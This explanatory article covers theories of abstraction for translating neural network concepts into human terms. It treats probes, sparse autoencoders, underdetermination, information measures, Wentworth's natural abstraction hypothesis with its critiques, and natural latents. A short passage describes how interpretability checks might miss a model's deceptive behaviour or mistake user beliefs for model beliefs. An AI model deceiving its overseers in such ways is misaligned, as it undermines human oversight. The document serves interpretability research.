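# Theories of abstraction for translating concepts between humans and AI systems

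## The problem of mismatched concepts

Theories of abstraction try to explain when a simple description of a system can stand in for a detailed one. An abstraction is a summary that keeps only the detail needed for some set of predictions. A weather map, for example, leaves out the atmosphere's molecules but keeps pressure, temperature and wind, which are enough to forecast tomorrow's rain. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up these theories because neural networks, the trained programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, may sort the world into categories that no person uses. Anyone who wants to understand a network's internals then needs a way to translate those categories into human terms, or at least to recognize when no human term fits.

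### How networks come by their concepts

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, the network turns an input into an output, a formula scores the output, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to improve the score. A language model's score depends on how much probability it gave to the word that came next, while a game-playing program's depends on who won. Neither score directly measures the quantities the network computes between input and output, so training tends to keep the ones that help, whether or not people have a name for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks (a field called mechanistic interpretability), notes that designers specify how a model learns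 but not what it learns.

A network trained to predict house prices might learn a single internal quantity that combines the age of the building, the slope of the street and the width of the front door, because the combination predicts prices better than the three features do separately. Surveyors have no word for this quantity, and nothing in the training objective would make the network split it into quantities they recognise.

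Training does push language models somewhat towards human concepts. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, using human categories, so a model that picks up those categories will predict the text better. This pressure is presumably weaker for a program that learns by playing against itself. For this reason, Barez and colleagues define a concept without reference to people, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, and the surveyor's nameless mixture might be one too.

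### Reading a network's internals

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and its representation of that input is the pattern of activations that encodes it. The word "bank" might produce one list of several thousand numbers in a sentence about a river and a different list in a sentence about a loan. These lists are unlabeled, and researchers commonly attach labels in two ways.

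A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a property the researcher has chosen. For example, a researcher might collect the activations for a thousand sentences, label each sentence as past or present tense, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about tense. This does not show that the network uses that information, and researchers can only use probes to test for properties they have already thought of.

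A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at a time. With activations of 1,000 numbers, the dictionary might hold 8,000 features, of which 32 are active for any one input. A researcher (or, increasingly, another language model) then reads the inputs on which a given feature is most active and writes a label such as "words of praise". The advantage over probes is that nobody has to name the concept in advance. But the label is still a human phrase, so a feature that no phrase describes well gets the closest one available.

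A label that is nearly right can do more harm than a missing one. In *Interpretability*, part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether researchers looking for a model's own beliefs are instead finding what the model thinks its user believes. Suppose researchers train a probe for belief only on conversations in which the user is right. The two concepts then agree in every example, so the probe scores well whichever one it has learned. They differ when the user is mistaken, which is also when an overseer would most want to know what the model itself believes.

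Barez and colleagues illustrate a related danger with a hypothetical safety team. The team examines the thousand features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless description can influence deceptive behaviour, and the team would not have examined it.

### Same predictions, different insides

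A network's predictions can match a person's in every case without the two sharing concepts, so comparing predictions can't replace examining the network's internals. A small example from probability shows why.

Two agents watch a coin and predict each flip. The flips are their observables, the quantities that both can measure and make predictions about. The first agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, unknown at the start and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The bias is a latent variable (or latent), a quantity in a model that explains the observations but is not observed directly. The second agent has no concept of bias and instead models the flips as draws from an urn that begins with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same kind. After *h* heads in *n* flips, both agents give the next head a probability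 of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). They also agree on the probability of every possible sequence, so no record of flips, however long, could favour one model over the other. For example, both give heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12.

The two models differ in their ontology, the set of concepts or latents an agent uses to model the world. One ontology contains a fixed property of a coin, while the other contains a growing collection of balls. A question such as "what is the bias?" has a direct answer in the first model, but in the second someone would first have to work out what, if anything, corresponds to the bias.

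Philosophers call this underdetermination, and its best-known advocate is W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, whose outlines match although the twigs inside run differently. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2009) illustrates a mild form of the idea with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total allows one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, but looking in the bag would settle the matter. In the strong form, no possible observation would settle it. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Quine in 1975 simply asserted that such rival structures exist, so readers who do not share the rest of his philosophy need to find an argument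 elsewhere. That is a fair complaint about scientific theories in general, but the coin and urn examples are sufficient argument for probabilistic models.

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, which narrows the possible interpretations but doesn't always leave only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations (rules for combining the elements of an algebraic structure). Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm these networks had learned. Stander and colleagues then argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. Wu and colleagues later found gaps in both and gave a broader account that incorporated the two. All three teams had full access to the networks, which were far simpler than a language model.

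*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's problem, then lists reasons to think that minds often converge on the same concepts anyway. Small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the candidates for its meaning. Neural networks seem to contain much structure that people can interpret, and researchers have had some success grafting parts of one network onto another. The paper concludes that convergence is largely the default, but that nobody can yet say when it is guaranteed. Convergence by default is still open to some doubt, since Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found the evidence from similarity scores between networks to be fragile.

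### Measuring the mismatch in bits

Concepts can overlap in part, and information theory supplies the usual measures of how far. Suppose that a network sorts photographs of birds into four internal types, A, B, C and D, each equally common. The entropy of the type is the average uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Four equally likely types give 2 bits.

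Now suppose that every A and every B is what people call a waterbird, and every C and D a land bird. Someone who hears only the human word still has two types to choose between. The conditional entropy H(X|Y), which is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, is therefore 1 bit. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

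I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here it is also 1 bit, so the word "waterbird" conveys half of what the network distinguishes. In the opposite direction, the internal type determines the human word, so H(Y|X) is zero. Translation can therefore be perfect in one direction and poor in the other, and a claim that two concepts "match" should specify the direction. Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy this way, to express how close one agent's latent is to being a function of another's.

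The last measure compares two probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

and it gives the extra bits that one pays, on average, for encoding things that follow P with a code designed for Q. If the four bird types in fact have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the best code spends 1.75 bits per photograph. A code designed for four equally common types spends 2 bits, so the divergence is 0.25. Researchers often use it to compare a model's outputs before and after they alter something inside. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, namely the price of treating two related variables as if they had nothing to do with each other.

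Barez and colleagues point out that these quantities measure how much information is present but do not directly establish what causes what. A representation might carry a full bit of information about waterbirds that has no effect on anything the network does afterwards.

### How researchers have stated the problem

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 open challenges. Its chapter on interpretability is a useful record of how the problem looked two years ago. The paper identifies two difficulties relevant to mismatched concepts.

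The first problem was that the abstractions behind interpretability methods were often doubtful. These methods must rely on assumptions about how networks compute, and those assumptions may be false. Some early methods treated a network as approximately linear near a given input. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that popular methods of this kind can do no better than random guessing about the model's behaviour. Other researchers had assumed that each neuron (a single unit of the network) specialises in one thing, but many neurons turned out to respond to several things that people see as unrelated.

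The second problem was concept mismatch. Nothing constrains a network to use human-like concepts, and Anwar and colleagues were most concerned about domains where AI systems outperform people. A method that starts from labelled examples of human concepts may miss a concept that nobody has labelled. A language model's explanation of itself may also be unfaithful, because the model may substitute the nearest human concept for the one it used. A method for extracting unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero already existed, but it appeared to be highly specific to that program, and Anwar and colleagues called for general procedures for translating between human and machine concepts. They also raised the alternative of training models from the outset to use concepts that people find natural.

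The tools have since improved much more than the statement of the problem. Sparse autoencoders now recover millions of features from large models, yet Barez and colleagues still say that concepts that matter to a model's computation but fit no human category are underexplored. In its agenda, AISI warns that future systems "may have alien concepts" far from anything people can interpret. It suggests stress-testing current methods on superhuman chess programs and on models of biological data, and says it knows of no prior work on this question.

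Any map from a network to a human-readable account discards information, and Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 review that nobody knows how much is lost or how far that loss contributes to the gaps in current explanations. The difficulty is close to circular, because measuring the loss would seem to require the understanding that the account was meant to provide. They also point out that a sparse autoencoder is a separate model standing in for the original. Two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, which is Quine's problem applied to the tool itself, so the autoencoder may contain features that the original lacks.

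### What a theory would have to provide

Taken together, these complaints amount to a specification. A general theory of abstraction for this purpose would provide four things:

1. Conditions under which a shared concept exists, so that one knows beforehand whether there is anything to translate.
2. A rule for translating it, which takes a state of the network and returns a statement in human terms, or the reverse.
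3. A measure of what the translation loses, preferably in units that allow comparison between one translation and another.
4. A test that the translation is right, which a merely plausible label would fail.

No existing theory provides all four in a form that works on large models. There are four main views of where to begin. The first is that the world determines which concepts are useful, so different minds studying the same world will tend to find the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to try to prove this under stated conditions. The second view is that concepts depend on what one wants to predict, so the right summary for one purpose may be useless for another. The third is that a translation is a causal map between the network and a simpler model, which one tests by changing something inside the network and checking whether the simpler model predicts the result. The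 fourth is that some machine concepts have no human counterpart, so people will have to learn them much as they learn the vocabulary of an unfamiliar science.

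## The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), has done the most to develop the view that the world itself determines which concepts are useful. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has low-dimensional summaries, meaning summaries that need only a few numbers, and that many kinds of mind, including human minds, will learn to use them. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he gives the example of a water bottle, which contains more than 10²³ atoms. Six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and a loose lid adds at most six more.

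The hypothesis combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information about the system that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries. The third, human compatibility, is that these summaries are mostly the concepts people already use in thought and language.

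Wentworth also expects gaps between natural abstractions, a claim that Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner drew out in their long 2023 analysis of his work. A turning gear has a speed ω and a temperature T, but a mind could in principle track ω²T instead, or any of endlessly many other combinations of the two. If minds did this, their concepts would form a continuum and every translation would be slightly wrong. On Wentworth's view, someone who has never seen snow may lack the concept, but two people who have it will not have slightly different intuitive notions of snow.

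### Information at a distance

Gases are the clearest case. A litre of air in a sealed, insulated box has about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description needs six numbers for each (three for position, three for velocity). Suppose someone measures all these numbers very precisely, though not perfectly, and wants to predict the state of the gas an hour later.

Collisions make this hopeless, because each one magnifies any error in the direction of travel. If every collision made the error ten times larger, an error of one part in 10²⁰ would ruin the prediction after about twenty collisions, and a molecule of air undergoes billions of collisions per second. Almost everything in the description therefore stops being useful almost at once. But collisions only pass energy from one molecule to another, so the total stays the same. The number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same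 too. Those three numbers hold everything in the original description that still helps, and temperature and pressure follow from them. In symbols,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

where X is the full state of the gas now, Y is its state much later, and f(X) is the short summary.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shares the hope behind the hypothesis but has criticised Wentworth's mathematics, explains why this should apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person. His example is predicting the velocity of one molecule of gas in a box after a long time. With perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power, one could simulate every collision. Anyone with much less knowledge or computing power can only give the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of velocities for a gas with that average energy. There is no better forecast between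 these two, so a somewhat cleverer mind would not find a "double energy" that improves on energy. It would end up with the same concept of energy that physicists have. This seems to be the best argument for convergence, at least for a gas in a box.

Wentworth extends the idea from time to space by treating the world as a causal graph, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Physical influence is local, so anything that leaves a region must cross its boundary. A boundary that carries all the influence between inside and outside is a Markov blanket. These blankets can be nested, and "far away" means beyond many of them. This definition doesn't set a distance in metres, and what counts as a natural abstraction can depend on direction. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, raised the case of a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction. Wentworth replied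 that the episode is a natural abstraction only within that cone of air, much as the speed of a gear inside a gearbox is of no use to someone outside it.

Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides by Wentworth, includes an example in which only a few numbers are useful. It lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in which variables move together. The first is 598,000, the second 121 and the third 0.19, so a single pattern accounts for nearly all the shared variation. An example chosen for a talk is weak evidence about most systems.

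### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's first general result, the Telephone Theorem (2021), is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two random bits, and every player repeats the first bit exactly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. The second bit carries 0.53 bits of information about its original value after one whisper, 0.32 after two, and less than 0.01 after ten. The first bit is always preserved, so the total information about the original message falls from 2 bits towards 1 as the line gets longer.

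The theorem assumes a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. A series of nested Markov blankets forms such a chain. The proof has three steps:

1. Information about M₀ can never increase from one stage to the next, and it can never fall below zero, so it must approach some limit.
2. Near that limit, each further stage loses almost nothing.
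3. Two successive late stages must then support almost the same estimate of the start, so P(M₀ | Mₜ) settles down as t grows.

Over a long enough distance, then, information either survives almost perfectly from each stage to the next or disappears.

However, many poor copies can together preserve a fact that no single copy preserves. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first, with small random errors, and then throwing the first away. Each new piece is then used to cut two more, and the process repeats. Individual lengths drift further from the original, but the number of pieces doubles each round, so the errors increasingly cancel in the average. After any number of rounds, the average length is about as accurate an estimate of the original as one of the first copies was. Wentworth later made this kind of redundancy central to his theory.

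The theorem does not limit how much information survives. It would still hold if every stage copied everything exactly, and the "summary" would then be as large as the system.

### The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Wentworth's other early theorem assumes that a small summary exists and derives the form the probability distribution must take. The classical version, from the 1930s, concerns repeated independent measurements. The number of heads is all one needs to estimate a coin's bias from a thousand flips, and one count is still enough for a million. Koopman, Pitman and Darmois showed that, under some technical conditions, only exponential families have summaries that stay small as measurements accumulate. This class of distributions includes coin flips and the bell curve.

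Wentworth's generalisation allows the measurements to influence one another, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. There are *n* variables X, some unknown parameters Θ, and a summary of X that has far fewer than *n* numbers and contains everything X reveals about Θ. Then, apart from a small number of exceptional variables, the distribution has the form

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(X)) · h(X)

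Each feature gᵢ depends on only a few neighbouring variables, U sets the weights, h does not involve Θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This would let a program searching for abstractions store some features and weights instead of an entire probability distribution.

Wentworth hoped to show that information at a distance always takes this form. In 2022 he mentioned a proof, which turned out to be wrong. He then told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought there was an 80% chance the whole statement was false.

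### Reasons to expect the hypothesis to hold

Neither theorem shows that small summaries are common, so the case for abstractability rests mostly on experience. Wentworth points to the success of science. Billions of things might affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. If distant details regularly mattered, few experiments would be repeatable. This argument is persuasive for physics and chemistry but less so for the social sciences, where nobody has found a similarly small set of variables that makes a society's behavior repeatable.

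Wentworth argues that different minds converge on the same abstractions because most of them need to predict and influence things at some distance from themselves. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the motion of each hair, because the hairs' motions never affect the mouse in a way it could foresee. Any other animal that cats hunt needs the same two facts, as would a robot built to avoid cats.

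His best-known argument is based on how quickly children learn words, and he quantifies it in the 2022 interview. A picture stored in a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 forms. A rule for recognising apples must label every one of them "apple" or "not apple", so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A learner with no preference among these rules would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, while a small child needs one or two. Natural abstractions would explain how children narrow the possibilities so far. But evolution also gave children similar brains, which could narrow the possibilities in the same way for each child, whether or not training does so for a machine. The argument therefore supports convergence among people more than convergence between people and machines.

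Wentworth concedes that a system could perform just as well without using natural abstractions. It could, for example, encrypt its inputs, work on the encrypted data, which looks like noise, and decrypt the result. He has no theorem showing that minds will converge on natural abstractions, but he expects them to because evolution and neural network training both seem to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's own parameters change a little.

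### What it would give alignment

People care about trees, windows and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum fields that make them up. Getting an AI system to respect human values requires specifying such things, and a theory of natural abstractions would greatly narrow the search for a way to do so. It would also help define "impact", since people worry about changes to large-scale objects, not about the motion of air molecules.

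Researchers could also expect to find familiar concepts inside a neural network if they knew what to look for. Wentworth's original goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would take any environment and report its abstractions in a standard form. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes the further ambition of finding the part of an AI system that represents its goals and substituting the user's values, written in the system's own concepts. The entry estimates that one to ten people work on the agenda full-time.

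In the best case, human values would be a natural abstraction, and even crude alignment methods might work. If ordinary concepts are natural abstractions but human values are not, AI systems would learn what people mean by "tree" or "harm", but developers would still have to align the systems' goals with human values.

### The critiques of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their analysis in March 2023, and Soares published his twelve days later. All four thought the hypothesis was worth pursuing, but they objected mainly to how much Wentworth claimed to have established.

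**Size of the summaries.** Wentworth had written that the core theory was about 80% complete and treated the existence of low-dimensional summaries as close to proven. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the telephone theorem does not establish how large the summaries are. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from physics that few quantities survive over long distances, and now thought this might not hold in general.

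Soares found the same problem with the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois result, which assumes that a small summary exists when that is what needed explaining. Having few unknowns does not guarantee a small summary. For example, if measurement errors follow a Cauchy distribution (a curve with very heavy tails), the centre may be the only unknown, but no summary shorter than the full list of measurements keeps everything they reveal about it. Wentworth acknowledged a "great big gap" that he had not been paying attention to, and it is still open. He and Lorell later proved that translation is possible under certain conditions, but it is unclear how often those conditions hold in the world.

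The telephone theorem describes what information survives in the limit of infinite distance, but useful concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it, but information about that speed is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. Soares had a similar complaint about another of Wentworth's results, which required infinitely many variables. He constructed a case in which the infinite answer was not the limit of the finite ones, and asked what we could learn from such a theorem about windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

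Wentworth accepted this criticism as well, and admitted that finite systems had proved harder than he expected. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, from May 2023, he looked for a better foundation than the telephone theorem, which he had relied on for about a year and a half. Work on natural latents followed at the end of that year. Natural latents are defined for finite sets of variables and allow for small errors, which largely answers the criticism. One qualification is a June 2024 post titled "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures", listed in *Natural Abstraction*, an index of writing on the subject.

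**Choice of variables.** What one part of a system reveals about a distant part can depend on how the system is divided into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a line. The two positions share information, because finding one particle on the right shows that the other is there too. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles. If the size of the gap doesn't depend on which side the particles are on, these two numbers share no information, and the supposed abstraction disappears.

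Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred division. Influence is local, so variables that mix distant patches of space are artificial, and re-describing a single patch does not change the information it carries about the others. Jenner objected that physicists routinely use the centre of mass of widely scattered particles, and that a long series of small, overlapping re-descriptions can add up to one that mixes everything. Wentworth's answer seems reasonable for gears and gases but helps less with language, which has no obvious equivalent of a patch of space. Later work has not supplied a general rule, and natural latents still depend on how one divides the observables.

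Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one agent stores X and the other stores a scrambled version f(X), each has all of the other's information, yet the second may never be able to recover X. Two minds could therefore share an abstraction in Wentworth's sense and be unable to translate it. Wentworth agreed entirely with this objection and said that he had been working on little else for the past month. But in 2025 he and Lorell were still measuring translation by conditional entropy, which also ignores the difficulty of extraction.

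**Experiments.** Nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, Chan, Lang and Jenner could find no major experiment. Wentworth had tried a few but had not written up either his attempts to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, which had basically failed, or his search for "local" abstractions in an image-generating network, which had gone well. He replied that he ran experiments to guide his own thinking, and that for the details he was unsure of, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. This is a fair defence of a private research strategy, but it gives other people little reason to change their minds about the hypothesis. Most of the evidence since then comes from researchers who compare separately trained networks, including some who work on the Platonic representation hypothesis,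 and who do not test Wentworth's mathematics directly.

Soares also doubted that the hypothesis would deliver what alignment needs even if someone repaired the theorems. Energy is a nearly unique natural abstraction of a gas, but he expects a definition loose enough to include windows to admit a great many natural abstractions. He expects a mind's architecture, training and goals to determine which of them it notices. Wentworth accepts that a mind's needs affect which abstractions it uses, as the example of snow shows. They disagree about how much different minds' abstractions would overlap, and no theorem yet bears on that.

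### What an experiment could refute

The telephone theorem is a mathematical result, so no experiment can refute it, but abstractability can be tested one system at a time. A researcher could simulate a system in detail and count how many numbers about one region help to predict a distant one. A large count would show that abstractability fails for that system, but the claim is about "most" systems, so testing it would require a representative sample of them.

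Convergence is harder to define and test. Researchers could train several kinds of network on a simulated world whose abstractions are known, then look for those abstractions inside the networks. But if they didn't find them, a defender of the hypothesis could always say the search method was too weak. It is also unclear which minds the hypothesis covers. Wentworth's working answer is distributed systems that arise from local selection pressures. This definition includes brains and neural networks but would be hard to apply to a borderline case.

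Even humans can find each other's concepts hard to understand, which is awkward for the hypothesis. Traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands track a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and the navigators had as much trouble with maps drawn from above, although both groups had human brains and were dealing with the same ocean. A defender can correctly reply that each group could learn the other's concepts with effort, but then the hypothesis predicts only which concepts minds can learn, not which ones they will use.

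The claim that natural abstractions have gaps between them is more open to refutation. It would be strong evidence against the claim if networks trained on slightly different tasks used smoothly varying mixtures, like the ω²T of the gear.

Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched a test of human compatibility using images of handwritten digits. A program would look for the smallest summary that makes the pixels independent of one another. If the hypothesis and the mathematics are both right, the summary should consist of the digit's identity and the handwriting style. A summary that sorted the images in a way nobody recognised would count against the hypothesis, the mathematics or both. They saw a difficulty with this test too, since the program might find the right information but store it in a form no one could read.

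## Natural latents and guaranteed translation

The telephone theorem describes what information survives over an infinite distance. Wentworth and Lorell later built a theory that works for as few as two observations. Two agents can make the same predictions but explain them with different latents, as with the biased coin and the growing urn, and Wentworth and Lorell used their theory to study when one agent can be sure that the other's latents contain its own. This question is narrower than whether minds converge.

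### Two agents and two observables

The two agents are Alice and Bob, and the observables are X₁ and X₂. X₁ and X₂ might be two patches of a photograph, or a machine's state this morning and tonight. Alice explains them with a latent A and Bob with a latent B, either of which may consist of several quantities.

The agents must agree on the observables, which means that both give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about anything else in the world. Each agent's latent must also account for everything that links the two observables, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. This condition is mediation, and for Alice it reads

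P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A)

The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because one roll is evidence about the next only through what it reveals about the bias. The rolls have to be independent given the bias in the agent's own model, whether or not the world works that way.

Alice wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, so that the value of Bob's latent always determines the value of hers. She doesn't know what B is, so the guarantee has to cover every latent Bob could use while meeting the two conditions above.

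She can have it if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that someone who sees only X₁ can work out A exactly, and so can someone who sees only X₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since any one patch shows it. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be worked out from either region. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

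### Why a natural latent always translates

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Bob's latent B mediates between X₁ and X₂, so for any fixed value of B, anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. Alice's latent A is redundant, so one can calculate it from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same value. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. A therefore has only one possible value for each value of B, which means that A is a function of B.

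This shows that naturalness is sufficient for the guarantee. It is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₁ can't vary with X₂ once X₁ is fixed. He could equally well use X₂. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob must cover both choices, so A must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is redundancy. Alice's latent already mediates by assumption, so it is natural. That assumption is needed because a constant could be translated into anyone's terms but would explain nothing.

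It also follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that any other mediator contains all its information, and the largest redundant quantity, meaning that it contains all the information in any other redundant quantity. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in how they represent the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

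Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfalls in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once one knows the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable (the larger of the two figures, if they differ). With two observables, the bound is

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

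where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. The factor of two comes from the way the proof works. It begins with a diagram in which B sits between X₁ and X₂, then hangs one copy of A from X₁ and another from X₂. Each copy adds at most one redundancy error. In the finished diagram B sits between two copies of A, and the error in treating those copies as independent given B turns out to equal H(A | B).

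### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which in effect shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, and the bias mediates between them exactly. The quantity to translate is the median of the first batch.

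The second batch usually has the same median as the first, but it may differ if the coin is so close to fair that either side could come up more often. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about ±0.03, so these coins lie in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The median has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty inside the band and almost none outside it, so the redundancy error should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

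This bound is loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy terms is needed, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly from the bias gives about 0.04 bits.

The agent that believes in the urn has no concept of bias, but the urn's contents after the first batch are also a latent. They mediate between the batches, because the second batch depends on the first only through the number of balls of each kind, and they determine the median of the first batch exactly. Both agents can therefore translate "this coin comes up heads more often than not", although their ontologies have nothing else in common.

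The median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time gives very different batches from one that does so 55% of the time, and the median doesn't distinguish them. Redundancy makes a concept translatable. A concept that also mediates is worth translating because it captures all the information that one part of the world carries about the other.

### When no natural latent exists

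Redundancy requires a quantity that one can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone, always with the same result. An exact natural latent therefore exists only if the observables always satisfy a constraint of the form f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given the shared value. (The constraint can be trivial. If the observables are already independent, for example, both functions can equal the same constant.) Many pairs of observables, including very simple ones, don't meet these conditions.

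Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of values can occur, so if a quantity computed from the first bit always matches one computed from the second, it must have the same value in all four cases. Such a constant does not explain why the bits tend to agree, as a natural latent must.

Approximate ones are not much better:

| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
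|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| A copy of the first bit | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| A hidden bit that both observed bits copy imperfectly | 0 | 0.298 bits |

The constant explains none of the information the two bits share. The copy explains all of it, but someone who sees only the second bit still lacks 0.469 bits of information about the first. The translation loses exactly that amount if Bob's latent is the second bit. The hidden bit is a compromise. Each observed bit copies it wrongly about 5% of the time, which spreads the error evenly, but the theorem then allows a loss of up to 0.6 bits in translating a concept that holds only 1 bit.

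The second bit of the whispered message behaves like this, so the original message and the copy after one whisper have no exact natural latent. After ten whispers, almost nothing of the second bit survives, and the first bit is very nearly a natural latent between the original message and the tenth copy, with no redundancy error and a mediation error below 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same pattern in any chain where one component of the state persists over some period while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The persistent component is an approximate natural latent between the start and end of that period. This recovers the useful part of the telephone theorem for finite distances, with a calculable error.

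### What the guarantee depends on

The most worrying assumption is that the agents make identical predictions. Researchers most want to translate the concepts of systems that predict better than people, and such systems break the assumption by definition. The theorem can still apply to any part of the world where people predict as well as the machine, since the agents only have to agree about X₁ and X₂.

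Near-agreement in predictions is not enough in general, because the error bound covers small failures of mediation and redundancy, not small differences in prediction. Suppose Alice thinks X₁ and X₂ are unrelated, so that a constant is an exact natural latent for her. Bob agrees, except that he allows a one in a thousand chance that the observables are two files of 10,000 bits each, in which corresponding bits agree 90% of the time. By one measure their predictions are almost the same, since the KL divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's is about 0.001 bits. Yet under Bob's predictions, the constant has a mediation error of more than 5 bits. Wentworth and Lorell have acknowledged the general problem, and say that a version of the theory that uses program length in place of probabilities tolerates approximate agreement.

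Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, so Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about the choice of variables applies here too. Describing the two bits that agree 90% of the time by the first bit's value and whether the second bit matches it makes a constant an exact natural latent. The theorem requires only one division that both agents accept, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

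Mediation is a fairly mild requirement for a good predictor. If a network reads the first half of a document and predicts the second half as well as anyone could from the first, then the activations that carry the prediction must hold everything in the first half that is relevant to the second, so they mediate between the halves. A network that predicts less well leaves some of the link between the halves unexplained, and ε_med includes that shortfall.

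The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. A thousand rolls of a die are a thousand observables, and each roll provides very little information about the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell address this by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Either block gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, so there is again an approximate natural latent. Grouping observables usually helps in this way, but someone has to choose the groups.

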